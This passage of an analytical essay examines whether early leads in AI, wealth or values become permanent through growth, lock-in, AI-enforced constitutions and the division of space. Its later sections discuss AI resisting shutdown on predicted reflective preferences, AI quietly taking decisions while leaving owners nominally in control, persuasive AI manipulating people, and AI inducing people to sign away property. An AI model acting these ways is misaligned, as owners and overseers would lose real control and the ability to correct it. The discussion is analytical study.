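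They move somewhat closer during the discussion. Davidson estimates that if AI rapidly improved its own software, a six-month lead might give the leader the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers, who would also think four times as fast and be much smarter. He accepts that reverse engineering could then be too slow. But he expects the software improvements to run out eventually, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. The outcome would then depend on how many factories and robots the leader had by then. He agrees that a leader who had more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of that point could outgrow everyone else.

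Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagree about whether anyone could build that much so quickly. Kokotajlo expects robots and factories to multiply very fast, though he says he is extremely unconfident in this forecast. Davidson doubts that physical capital would double in under three months at such an early stage. He also points out that the leader would need help from companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around such a company, for example by buying it or hiring away its employees.

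Kokotajlo suggests that even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He then partly retracts this, because the US has more than ten times Israel's computing power and would probably catch up quickly. A lead in months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power the follower has.

### From countries to owners

Davidson's argument works only if the leader has, or can create, its own economy. People with different values mostly share one economy. The owner of the fund and the owner who wants people to live well can buy shares in the same robot factory and earn the same return on each dollar. If the whole economy followed Davidson's equation, every fortune would grow at the rate *kY*, where *Y* is the output of the whole economy, so someone with 1% of the wealth would still have 1% after total wealth had grown a thousandfold.

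Simple-goal actors could try to separate by trading only with each other. If they held 10% of resources, this would be a mistake, because increasing returns favor the larger economy, so the other 90% would grow faster. The complex-value holders are probably the larger side at first.

A growth penalty lowers the threshold a little. Suppose the two sides have separate economies that both follow Davidson's equation, except that complex-value holders grow at only 1 − *f* times the normal rate for their size. Simple-goal actors then grow faster if *S* > (1 − *f*)*C*, that is, if their share of the total exceeds (1 − *f*)/(2 − *f*). For a penalty of 25%, the threshold is 43%. Below that share, the complex-value holders' larger size outweighs the penalty, so simple-goal actors would have to get from 10% to 43% in some other way before their lead could grow by itself.

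Agents with easily specified goals are also unlikely to form a bloc. Someone who wants the largest possible fund balance has no reason to turn down profitable trades with people who have other values. A company that pursues profit and a machine that makes paperclips have no more in common with each other than with anyone else, so they would have no shared ideology or government to hold them together.

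A single company is a more plausible case. It has one management and can refuse trades that would help its rivals, and profit is an easily specified goal. An appendix to Davidson's essay describes how a company might outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before anyone else caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimates that doubling would take a year just after AI can do human work in general, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

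Davidson later decided that a company might begin this race with better AI than he had assumed, which makes fast doubling more plausible. In the comments he considers a company with a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital. It would have to double its capital about every 17 days on average to pass $400 trillion in that time, and he would still bet against it.

Even if a company won this race, most of the resources might go toward complex values, as long as its shareholders could decide how to spend the profits. Christiano's worry about PepsiCo applies only if shareholders have lost control of the company.

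The size of an investor's fortune can still matter inside a shared economy when the best AI isn't for sale. Kokotajlo expects a company with a monopoly to keep its best systems and sell the second best. Others could try to build their own, but the fixed cost is large. Suppose a private model costs $50 billion a year and raises an investor's annual return by five percentage points. Only an investor with more than $1 trillion would gain from it. Smaller investors could pool their money in a fund. They wouldn't need to agree on what a good life is, because for now they all want higher returns, but they would need to trust the fund to give their money back.

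### Leads that grow through adoption

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur gave a general account of how early, accidental leads become permanent. In his model, the lead grows because people choose what others have already chosen, even though large fortunes grow no faster than small ones.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete for users, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and the other half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience. Someone who naturally prefers A gets *a* + *rn*_A from choosing A and *b* + *rn*_B from choosing B. Here *a* is larger than *b*, *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of earlier users, and *r* is the benefit that each of them adds. This person will choose B anyway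 if

*n*_B − *n*_A > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

Suppose the natural preference is worth 5 and each earlier user adds 0.1, with the same numbers for people who prefer B. Then people abandon their favourite once the other technology is more than 50 users ahead. Until that happens, the lead wanders at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. It eventually passes 50 in one direction, after about 2,600 users on average, and from then on everyone chooses the same technology. The winner may be the one that would have been worse in the long run. If *r* were zero, nobody would ever switch, and each technology would end up with about half the users.

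A head start changes the chances. If A begins 20 users ahead, it wins about 70% of the time.

Methods of training AI could compete in a similar way. Suppose developers can either train AI on quick, checkable rewards or use a slower method, where they ask people a year later whether the AI really helped them. Everyone who uses the quick method adds software, data and experienced engineers, which make it more attractive to the next developer. After a few years, even developers who would prefer the slower method might choose the quick one. Complex-value holders would keep their money, but the AI they could buy would pursue proxies. Their resources would go toward simple goals even after someone had invented a good alternative, because the alternative would start without the software, data and engineers that the quick method had accumulated.

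This kind of lead is easier to reverse than it is in Arthur's basic model, where each user chooses once and nobody sells a technology at a loss to attract users. In reality, a government or a group of wealthy donors could pay the first hundred developers to use the slower method. AI might make it easy to convert tools from one method to the other. And the benefit of having more users may level off. If that benefit could never exceed 4 in the example, a preference worth 5 would always outweigh it, and both technologies would survive.

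Researchers could test for a lead of this kind by asking developers which method they would choose if both had equally good tools and data. If many would choose the slower method but use the quick one anyway, early adoption is probably sustaining the lead.

### How quickly followers catch up

A lead in AI is worth less if others can soon buy the same abilities cheaply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs a large company $1 million today would cost a smaller one $77,000 next year and less than $6,000 the year after. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a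 premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

However, these prices are for questions with checkable answers. A commenter on the article argues that open-ended work also needs retries and a person to approve the result, and expects its full cost to fall much more slowly. Complex-value holders probably pay the most in these extra costs. Another commenter asks how much of the fall in price reflects AI companies selling at a loss.

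Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. The lag is longer in hacking and other cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the figure in its title on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of such skills. The best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

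Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can do, and finds that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If that doubling time fell to 1.1 months and the lag stayed the same, they could do tasks 16 times as long. Mozilla found that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, which would let them catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued. That estimate may be too hopeful, because Mozilla supports open source and also writes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

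All these lags compare released models. A company that uses a better model internally has a longer lead than they show.

Hardware is harder to copy than software. A follower who downloads a good model for free still needs chips to run millions of copies of it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most owners, though, can rent computing power and buy shares in the companies that own it, which a country under an export ban could not do.

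### Signs of acceleration

AI progress has sped up, but so far the data look more like a few steps than a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well several curves predict held-out data, including a hyperbola, the same kind of curve as Davidson's equation. Three of the four measures of progress showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for other models. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

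More recent data suggest a larger change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

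AI that improves AI could cause such a break, but so could several ordinary delays ending at the same time. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the fast decline in loss should slow again once the backlog is used up. Loss also leaves out a large part of progress because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

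There is a similar dispute about Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a METR investigation as showing that the company's progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

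The two readings imply opposite answers to our question. If AI research speeds up further research inside each company, a small lead could become a large one. If the same method reached Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI, it spread well enough for the follower to catch up and take the lead. Both may have happened.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, looks at whether the feedback would continue without more computing hardware. Better AI provides more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better AI. If a 10% improvement in AI leads, after one round, to a further improvement of 11%, the next round will be larger again and progress will accelerate. If it leads to only 8%, the effect will gradually fade. Davidson now thinks that better AI adds much more labour than he had believed, and that research has already become about twice as fast without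 running short of computing power for experiments, though that shortage could still come later. He considers a lasting acceleration more likely than he did before, but far from inevitable.

Explosive growth is not yet visible in the wider economy. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). At that rate, output would double in about 16 years. Davidson's argument requires output to double every couple of years, but only once AI and robots can do most work, so one quarter's figure can't refute it. The growth rate does affect how much a lead is worth now. At 4.3% a year, a country six months behind has about 2% less output than it would have without the delay. If output doubled every two years, the same delay would leave it with about 16%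 less.

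## Dating the point after which shares stop changing

A temporary lead can become permanent if something fixes everyone's share before the lead fades. The two countries whose outputs start at 1.1 and 1 become equal once both reach the limits of technology, but shortly before that the leader produces eleven times as much as the follower. If they divided a permanent resource in proportion to output, the leader would get 52% of it on the first day, 92% shortly before the limit, and 50% after both had reached the limit. So we need to know when such a division might happen and how much of the specification gap will be left by then.

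### What counts as lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Suppose a well-informed observer thinks today that simple-goal actors could end up with anything from 2% to 95% of resources. A treaty that narrows this range to between 20% and 26% would lock in their share, even though it could still move a little.

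The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on whose abilities count. For example, a dictator who could free everyone tomorrow, but never will, has not made change impossible. They admit that their own definition treats a rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time.

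Who owns resources and what those owners value can lock in separately. If property never changed hands but owners kept changing their values, the simple-goal share would keep moving. In the earlier example, 5% of complex-value resources moved to simple goals at each doubling and 2% of simple-goal resources moved back, so the share approached 71% regardless of where it started.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

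People find it hard to control the distant future because they die and their successors reinterpret what they wrote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove this obstacle. The philosopher William MacAskill turns their argument into a procedure in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government that wanted to make a constitution permanent could:

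1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AI the means to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Load the original from time to time and have it check the AIs that do the daily work, since these keep learning and their goals might drift.

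MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Keeping the copies accurate is the easy part. If each of three independent copies has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given point in the data, the majority is wrong there about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the figure is about 0.001%. A vote among AIs with slightly different experience can also remove random drift in judgement, but it doesn't help when the same new experience leads all of them to the same mistake. The institution could then ask a freshly loaded copy, or keep its AIs away from the question. Taken to the extreme, the second option would mean stopping all philosophy and perhaps technological progress.

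Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and fending off threats solid, but are less sure that AIs would stay faithful over very long periods. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They are claiming that this is feasible, not predicting that people will do it. The claim also assumes that alignment works and that the institution has the backing of most of the world's economic and military power.

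In principle, the method would preserve complex values as well as simple ones. A written text records little of what its writers thought, but an AI could spend years asking the founders about difficult cases and remember all the answers. However, if the founders set it up too early, the method could preserve a misunderstanding of their values. Suppose they want people to live well, but the best AI they can train understands this as a high satisfaction score. The checks in the fourth step would detect any later departure from that score, but would never reveal that it was the wrong goal, because the original AI has the same misunderstanding.

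### Owners who never change

Some other mechanisms MacAskill describes affect owners rather than institutions. Today a fortune usually passes within a few decades to heirs who may want something else. If people or digital minds could live indefinitely, or design successors who share their preferences, this turnover might nearly stop. People might also learn to edit their own minds. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind.

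An owner who is still trying to find out what living well means has a good reason not to fix her preferences, while the owner of the fund has less reason to hesitate. If only the owners on the simple-goal side stopped changing their minds in the example above, the complex-value side would still lose 5% at each doubling and get nothing back, so the simple-goal share would approach 100% instead of 71%.

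It isn't clear how much death matters for political power. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, since most lose power in other ways. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China.

Other developments would make plans less likely to fail. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, no new technology would upset the existing order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Defence-dominance could have a similar effect without a world government, because even weak owners could keep what they held. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but MacAskill points out that the advantage could be permanent if technology still favours defenders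 when invention ends.

### Lock-in escape velocity

The decisive moment may come before any of these technologies exist. MacAskill describes a government that can very probably stay in power for 10 years and uses that time to secure its power for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the government can keep power permanently depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% in each period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, about 10,000 years in total, and it eventually loses power. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power. Someone watching the first 30 years could hardly tell these two cases apart.

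MacAskill thinks escape velocity is probably already possible. He suggests that even the American founders may have achieved it for some of their values, if the United States leads in AI and builds liberal ideas into lasting institutions. Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

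MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model. It is consistent with a one-in-three chance that everything will be settled this century and a two-in-three chance that nothing will be, but also with certainty that a third of the question will be settled. A one-third fall in variance would reduce the standard deviation by only 18%.

### Dividing up space

The clearest way for a temporary lead in wealth to become permanent is by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have far more than everything people own now. Davidson supposes that the United States temporarily produces 90% of world output. If each country then claimed only a share of the solar system proportional to its output, the United States would own 90% of it permanently, even after the others had caught up in technology.

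A proportional division between owners with simple goals and owners with complex goals would likewise freeze whatever shares the growth penalty had produced by then. Owners with complex goals would do better to divide sooner if owners with simple goals are still gaining share, and to wait if they themselves are catching up.

Other stars would probably be claimed after the solar system. MacAskill writes that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would likely be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach. An hour of that output equals about 114,000 years of all the sunlight that falls on Earth. A few probes to nearby stars would need far less energy, but to claim nearly everything, someone would first have to build an enormous industry around the Sun. The division of the solar system may therefore largely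 decide the division of the stars.

There is no settled rule for mining in space or for dividing star systems. The Space Review reports that countries disagree on how to interpret the Outer Space Treaty's principles, including the use of space in the interests of all countries. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have each passed their own laws on space mining. MacAskill mentions three ways to divide star systems, and each would reward a different kind of lead.

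Under "finders keepers", the ability to launch early matters most. Wealth helps, but so do haste and a willingness to skip safeguards.

In an auction for the stars, the richest bidders can buy the most, but they may choose to spend their wealth on other things. Suppose simple-goal actors hold 23% of wealth and bid all of it, while complex-value holders bid half of theirs and spend the rest on living well now. The simple-goal actors then get 37% of the stars.

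A principled allocation could ignore wealth, for example by giving every living person an equal claim. A company or an AI-run fund would then start with nothing. MacAskill warns that the principle might be misguided, and even an allocation based on a good principle might not last once people can trade their claims. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) criticizes a scenario in which people receive claims to distant galaxies and may sell them, so that wealth from before AGI turns into permanent ownership of the cosmos. The essay compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

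Sales would tend to favour goals that never run out of uses for resources. Someone who wants the largest possible fund balance gains as much from a thousandth galaxy as from the first, whereas someone who wants a comfortable life gains little from even a second. Some complex values are also like this because, according to the same essay, more energy could support more years of life almost without limit.

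### When a division enlarges a lead

A division need not be proportional. Economists who study contests often use a formula in which a side with a share *s* of the resources wins

*s*^*r* / (*s*^*r* + (1 − *s*)^*r*)

of the prize. The number *r* measures how strongly the contest favours the larger side. If *r* is 1, each side wins in proportion to what it has. In terms of odds the rule is simpler, because odds of *O* become *O*^*r*.

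At *r* = 2, a side with 60% of resources wins 69% of the prize, while a side with 30% wins 16%. At *r* = ½, the side with 30% would win 40%.

Several things could push *r* above 1 in the solar system. Forethought's podcast says that whoever industrializes it first could take scarce orbital positions, have more chances to learn from mistakes, and build with material that nobody has to launch from Earth. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could use the extra energy to outgrow everyone else without military action. But a head start in space may not be decisive. In the discussion around *3 Stages of Competition for the Long Term Future*, one writer would worry about controlling a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun with ordinary AGI if a rival on Earth had superintelligence.

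An enlarging contest would hurt simple-goal actors as long as they were the smaller side. In one of the earlier cases, a fading growth penalty raised their share from 10% to 23%. A contest with *r* = 2 would then reduce it to about 8%, less than they began with. Without the early gain, the same contest would have reduced their share from 10% to 1.2%. Their early advantage would therefore multiply their final share by almost seven, compared with 2.3 under a proportional division.

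The formula gives a very different answer if owners compete individually. Suppose a single profit-seeking company holds 30% of resources and seventy people with complex values hold 1% each. At *r* = 2, each competitor's winnings are proportional to the square of its resources, so the company wins 0.09/(0.09 + 70 × 0.0001), or 93%. If the seventy people pooled their resources, the company would win 16%. To pool, they have to agree on who gets what afterwards, which is harder when their goals are difficult to write into a contract.

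### The cost of waiting to launch

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about whether goodness can compete warned that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect, and make it harder to install safeguards everywhere before the probes left. Defence-dominance makes this worse, because the safer a star system is once claimed, the greater the advantage of arriving first. Another comment gives a probability of about 80% that space is mostly defence-dominant.

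The loss from a delay depends on the speed of the first probes. If they travel at 99% of the speed of light, a group that launches a year later cannot be the first to reach any star within 99 light-years, even at the speed of light. Farther away, slightly faster probes would overtake the first ones. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a group that spent the year thinking and also developed better engines might lose very little. If the first probes travel at 99.99% of the speed of light, a one-year delay loses every star within about 10,000 light-years.

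A reflective owner could also launch probes at once and decide later what to do with the stars they reach. The probes MacAskill describes could build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for instructions, so a claimed star would be a form of flexible influence. This helps someone who is unsure what to do with a star, but not someone who is unsure whether settling it is safe or who can't yet build an AI she would trust alone for a thousand years.

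### Why shares might keep changing

Every past regime that tried to last forever has failed or is still young. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues trace such failures to foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and argue that a dominant institution with loyal AI could prevent all four. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in most important century lock in* (Cold Takes) adds that governments have never been able to monitor most of what happens under them, and that natural disasters have disrupted societies. Better technology could change both. History is therefore weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems, but it offers no example of lock-in succeeding, and there may be causes of change that nobody has listed.

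Competition could also keep changing values after AI has taken over most work. An owner who wants her values to survive has to make sure that every new AI she builds shares them. An owner who only wants many powerful successors, of any kind, can skip these checks and expand faster. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, the careful owner could copy this fast expansion now and return to her values later. But she would have to skip the checks too, and then there may be no successors who want to return to her values.

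This pressure would favour undemanding goals more than simple ones. A machine that makes paperclips also has to check its successors, although counting paperclips is easier than judging whether people live well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that once a coalition dominates and can build as many loyal AIs as it likes, new inventions are unlikely to let rivals overthrow it. This is fairly convincing for a world government, but much less so for thousands of owners with similar shares.

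Distance raises a different problem. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond. No central government could enforce a law on that scale. Settlements would slowly drift away from the civilizations that founded them, and with billions of galaxies, some would certainly go badly wrong.

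Distance protects a settlement from conquerors, but it also makes it hard for the people who sent the settlers to control the settlers' values. A fund could therefore nominally keep its 23% of the stars for a billion years while the settlers forgot the fund and began to care about something else. *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every probe to enforce a short list of rules wherever it lands. The paper acknowledges that sending out such AIs would itself be a lock-in event, and that a bad list of rules could be impossible to correct.

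Finally, today's wealth may matter little by the time anyone divides up space. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that even an AI that nominally respected property could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. In that case, the odds calculated from growth rates would apply only to the years before the AI took over. The argument concerns AI that doesn't share its owners' aims, so it is much weaker if alignment has worked.

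### Comparing lock-in with the closing of the gap

Forecasts for the main events in AI differ by more than a decade. On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. This means roughly AI that can do the mental work a typical person can. In a debate on 27 November, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts concern different events, so part of the gap between them is not disagreement.

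The date also depends on what governments do. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Neither Legg nor Erdil forecasts a date for lock-in. An AI that can do a typical person's mental work doesn't control an army or own a solar collector, and Finnveden and colleagues expect that developing AI stable enough to run a permanent institution could take longer. But if MacAskill is right about escape velocity, a government could gain a lasting hold on power before full automation.

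How much the date matters depends on growth, because a growth penalty barely changes shares until growth speeds up. Even if output kept growing at 4.3% a year, the American rate in the third quarter of 2026 and well above the usual pace, three years of a 25% penalty would raise a simple-goal share from 10% to only 10.3%. Most of the shift would happen after growth speeds up and before someone divides the permanent resources.

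Suppose that the penalty is 25% at the start of 2027 and shrinks in step with the specification gap, and that simple-goal actors hold 10% of resources when fast growth begins. Resources then double ten times, so quickly that the gap hardly changes, after which a proportional division makes the shares permanent. The table shows the permanent simple-goal share and, in brackets, the fraction of the gap still open.

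| How the gap closes | Fast growth begins in 2030 | In 2035 | In 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 12% (13% of the gap left) | 10% (under 1%) | 10% (almost none) |
| Halves every 3 years | 21% (50%) | 13% (16%) | 10% (2%) |
| Halves every 10 years | 31% (81%) | 23% (57%) | 15% (29%) |
| Half never closes, the rest halves every 3 years | 29% (75%) | 23% (58%) | 21% (51%) |

If the gap halves every year, the forecasters' disagreement hardly matters for shares. It matters most when the gap closes over several years or decades, since the permanent share can then differ by a factor of two. If half the gap never closes, a delay from 2035 to 2045 gains very little. Calendar years may be the wrong measure, because AI capable of starting fast growth might also speed up work on specification. The numbers for 2030 would then be too high, unless that work depends on people first finding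 out what they want.

The table also makes the early dates look better than they are. If growth takes off in 2030 and the gap halves every ten years, complex-value holders keep 69% of resources, but the AIs managing those resources would still have four fifths of today's specification gap. Unless the owners could correct those AIs later, part of the 69% would go to proxies too.

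## Choosing a response while the gap is open

Christiano's preferred response to the specification gap is for AI to gather flexible influence now and for people to decide later what to use it for. This relies on the fact that an owner who can still correct her AI in 2050 doesn't need it to understand her values in 2030.

### Gathering influence now and choosing later

The owner would tell the AI, roughly, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", as Christiano puts it. Gaining resources is an easily specified goal. Keeping her in control is harder to check, because an AI could leave her name on every account and still make all the important decisions itself.

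Dai thinks these two aims conflict. An AI is "corrigible" if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, even when they want to switch it off. A corrigible AI that defers to what its owner wants today also defers to her mistakes, such as overlooking a valuable position until a rival has taken it. An AI that overruled her would compete better, but she would no longer be in control.

Dai also suspects that Christiano uses "short-term preferences" in two senses. In Christiano's earlier writing, an AI learns preferences such as its user's wish for an appointment on Tuesday that doesn't inconvenience anybody. That sounds safe, but it won't win a contest for resources. The other sense includes "acquire flexible influence", a much broader request that might win one.

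Christiano answers that he meant the narrow designs as steps in training. The AI that people end up using would learn from an even smarter one, which knows as much about valuable resources as any unaligned rival. He adds that he means short-term preferences *on reflection*, which are what the owner would want in the near future if she understood the situation. She often can't tell whether she is in control, so the AI has to go by what "in control" would mean to her after careful thought, not by her present impression.

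This makes the AI more competitive, but Dai points out that an AI that follows its owner's reflective preferences might resist being switched off if it predicts that, on reflection, she would want it to keep running. Christiano accepts that people may prefer, on reflection, an AI that is not corrigible, but suggests that they may want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard against errors.

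His answer brings back part of the problem that postponement was supposed to avoid, because the AI now has to predict what someone would think after reflection. The problem is smaller, though, because the predictions concern control and resources, not the whole question of how to live. An off switch that always works limits the damage and slows growth only modestly. If complex-value holders lose one week of growth a year to needless stops, they grow about 2% more slowly, and ten doublings raise a simple-goal share from 10% to only 11%.

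Failure would be hard to see, because the accounts would show healthy growth until the owner tried to use the money. She could test for it by regularly asking the AI to sell some asset and give her the proceeds. If this takes longer every year, or the AI always has a good reason to wait, her influence is less flexible than it looks.

### Staying able to choose

Someone has to be around later to choose, so the owner has to spend resources on her safety, protection from manipulation and time to think.

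Physical safety probably gets cheaper relative to her wealth. Suppose she has $1 million, earns 20% a year and spends a quarter of those returns, $50,000 a year, on protection. If the cost stays the same while her fortune doubles ten times, it will be only about 0.02% of her returns. Christiano thinks people could, as a last resort, go into storage and wake up later, though he expects most would be very unhappy with a world where this was necessary.

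Protecting people from manipulation may not get easier, because as AI improves, so does its ability to persuade. People could protect themselves by talking to each other only in carefully controlled settings, but many would refuse, and conversation is one way people find out what they value. Christiano also worries that an AI could search for an argument that convinces people to maximize, for example, the complexity of the universe, and that no equally persuasive argument would exist for subtler values.

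Successful manipulation would look a lot like reflection, because owners would report that they had thought hard and settled on something simple. One warning sign would be that their conclusions depended on which AI they had talked to.

### Expanding first

Carl Shulman made an older argument for patience in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start settling space at about the same time. One wants to create people with rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible, like Carlsmith's locusts. Shulman argued that the first would be almost exactly as competitive as the second, because it could expand at nearly full speed until it reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating those lives.

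Its probes would need extra instructions for what to do at the end. They would already carry enormous amounts of technical and astronomical data, so Shulman estimated that the instructions might add a billionth to this data and slow the probes by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end before this delay grew large enough to decide it, as it eventually would if the probes could keep reaching new galaxies forever.

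The instructions could be to obey later orders, as with the waiting probes MacAskill describes. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilization that held much of the early frontier, but he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

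The estimate covers only the burden of carrying the instructions, not the difficulty of making probes follow them. Another commenter pointed out that the settlers must keep the same goals along the way and be able to defend what they claim. If burning whole galaxies made the locusts 1% faster, they would lead by about 100 million light-years after traveling 10 billion. Shulman expects the patient civilization to burn some resources for speed too, which would help it compete but leave it with less at the end. Nobody knows how much speed such burning would add.

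### Taxing or stopping a minority

A majority can respond to a minority's strategy by copying it or by stopping the minority from using it. Christiano mentions taxing savers as a way for a majority to win back a one-time advantage.

A tax could also cancel a growth penalty for as long as the penalty lasts. If the penalty is *f* and the simple-goal share of resources is *s*, a tax of *f*(1 − *s*) on simple-goal actors' returns keeps shares constant, provided that complex-value holders receive the revenue. For two equal fortunes that grow at 20% and 15%, the penalty is 25% and the tax rate is 12.5%. The tax takes 2.5 percentage points from the faster fortune's growth and adds them to the slower one's, so both grow at 17.5%. If simple-goal actors hold only 10% of resources, the rate rises to 22.5%, because the revenue is spread across more complex-value wealth.

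However, a tax office can observe how much money a fund has but not what the fund's goals are. A fund that pursues profit for its own sake may look exactly like one that will eventually pay for schools. The government could tax something it can observe, such as AI-run funds with no human beneficiaries, but then the funds would add a few nominal ones. If revenue fell while AI-run wealth kept growing, that would suggest the money had moved into forms the tax didn't cover.

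The majority also has to notice the minority in time. A commenter on Christiano's essay argues that a group planning to wipe out everyone else would hide, and that with today's technology even 0.25% of the world's resources would give it a high chance of success. The figure is a guess, but neither taxes nor copying would help after such an attack.

### Sharing methods

Complex-value holders would need less protection if they got better AI sooner. In the earlier example, a 10% growth penalty that halved every ten doublings raised the simple-goal share from 10% to 23%. If shared methods made the penalty halve every five doublings instead, the share would level off at about 15%.

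Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his company's version of this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. Recruitment also puts pressure on those companies. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

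Many of these techniques would also help the fund's owner, so they wouldn't narrow the gap. Records of whether people were glad a year later that they had taken an AI's advice would do more for complex values. These records are expensive to collect but cheap to copy, so they are especially worth sharing.

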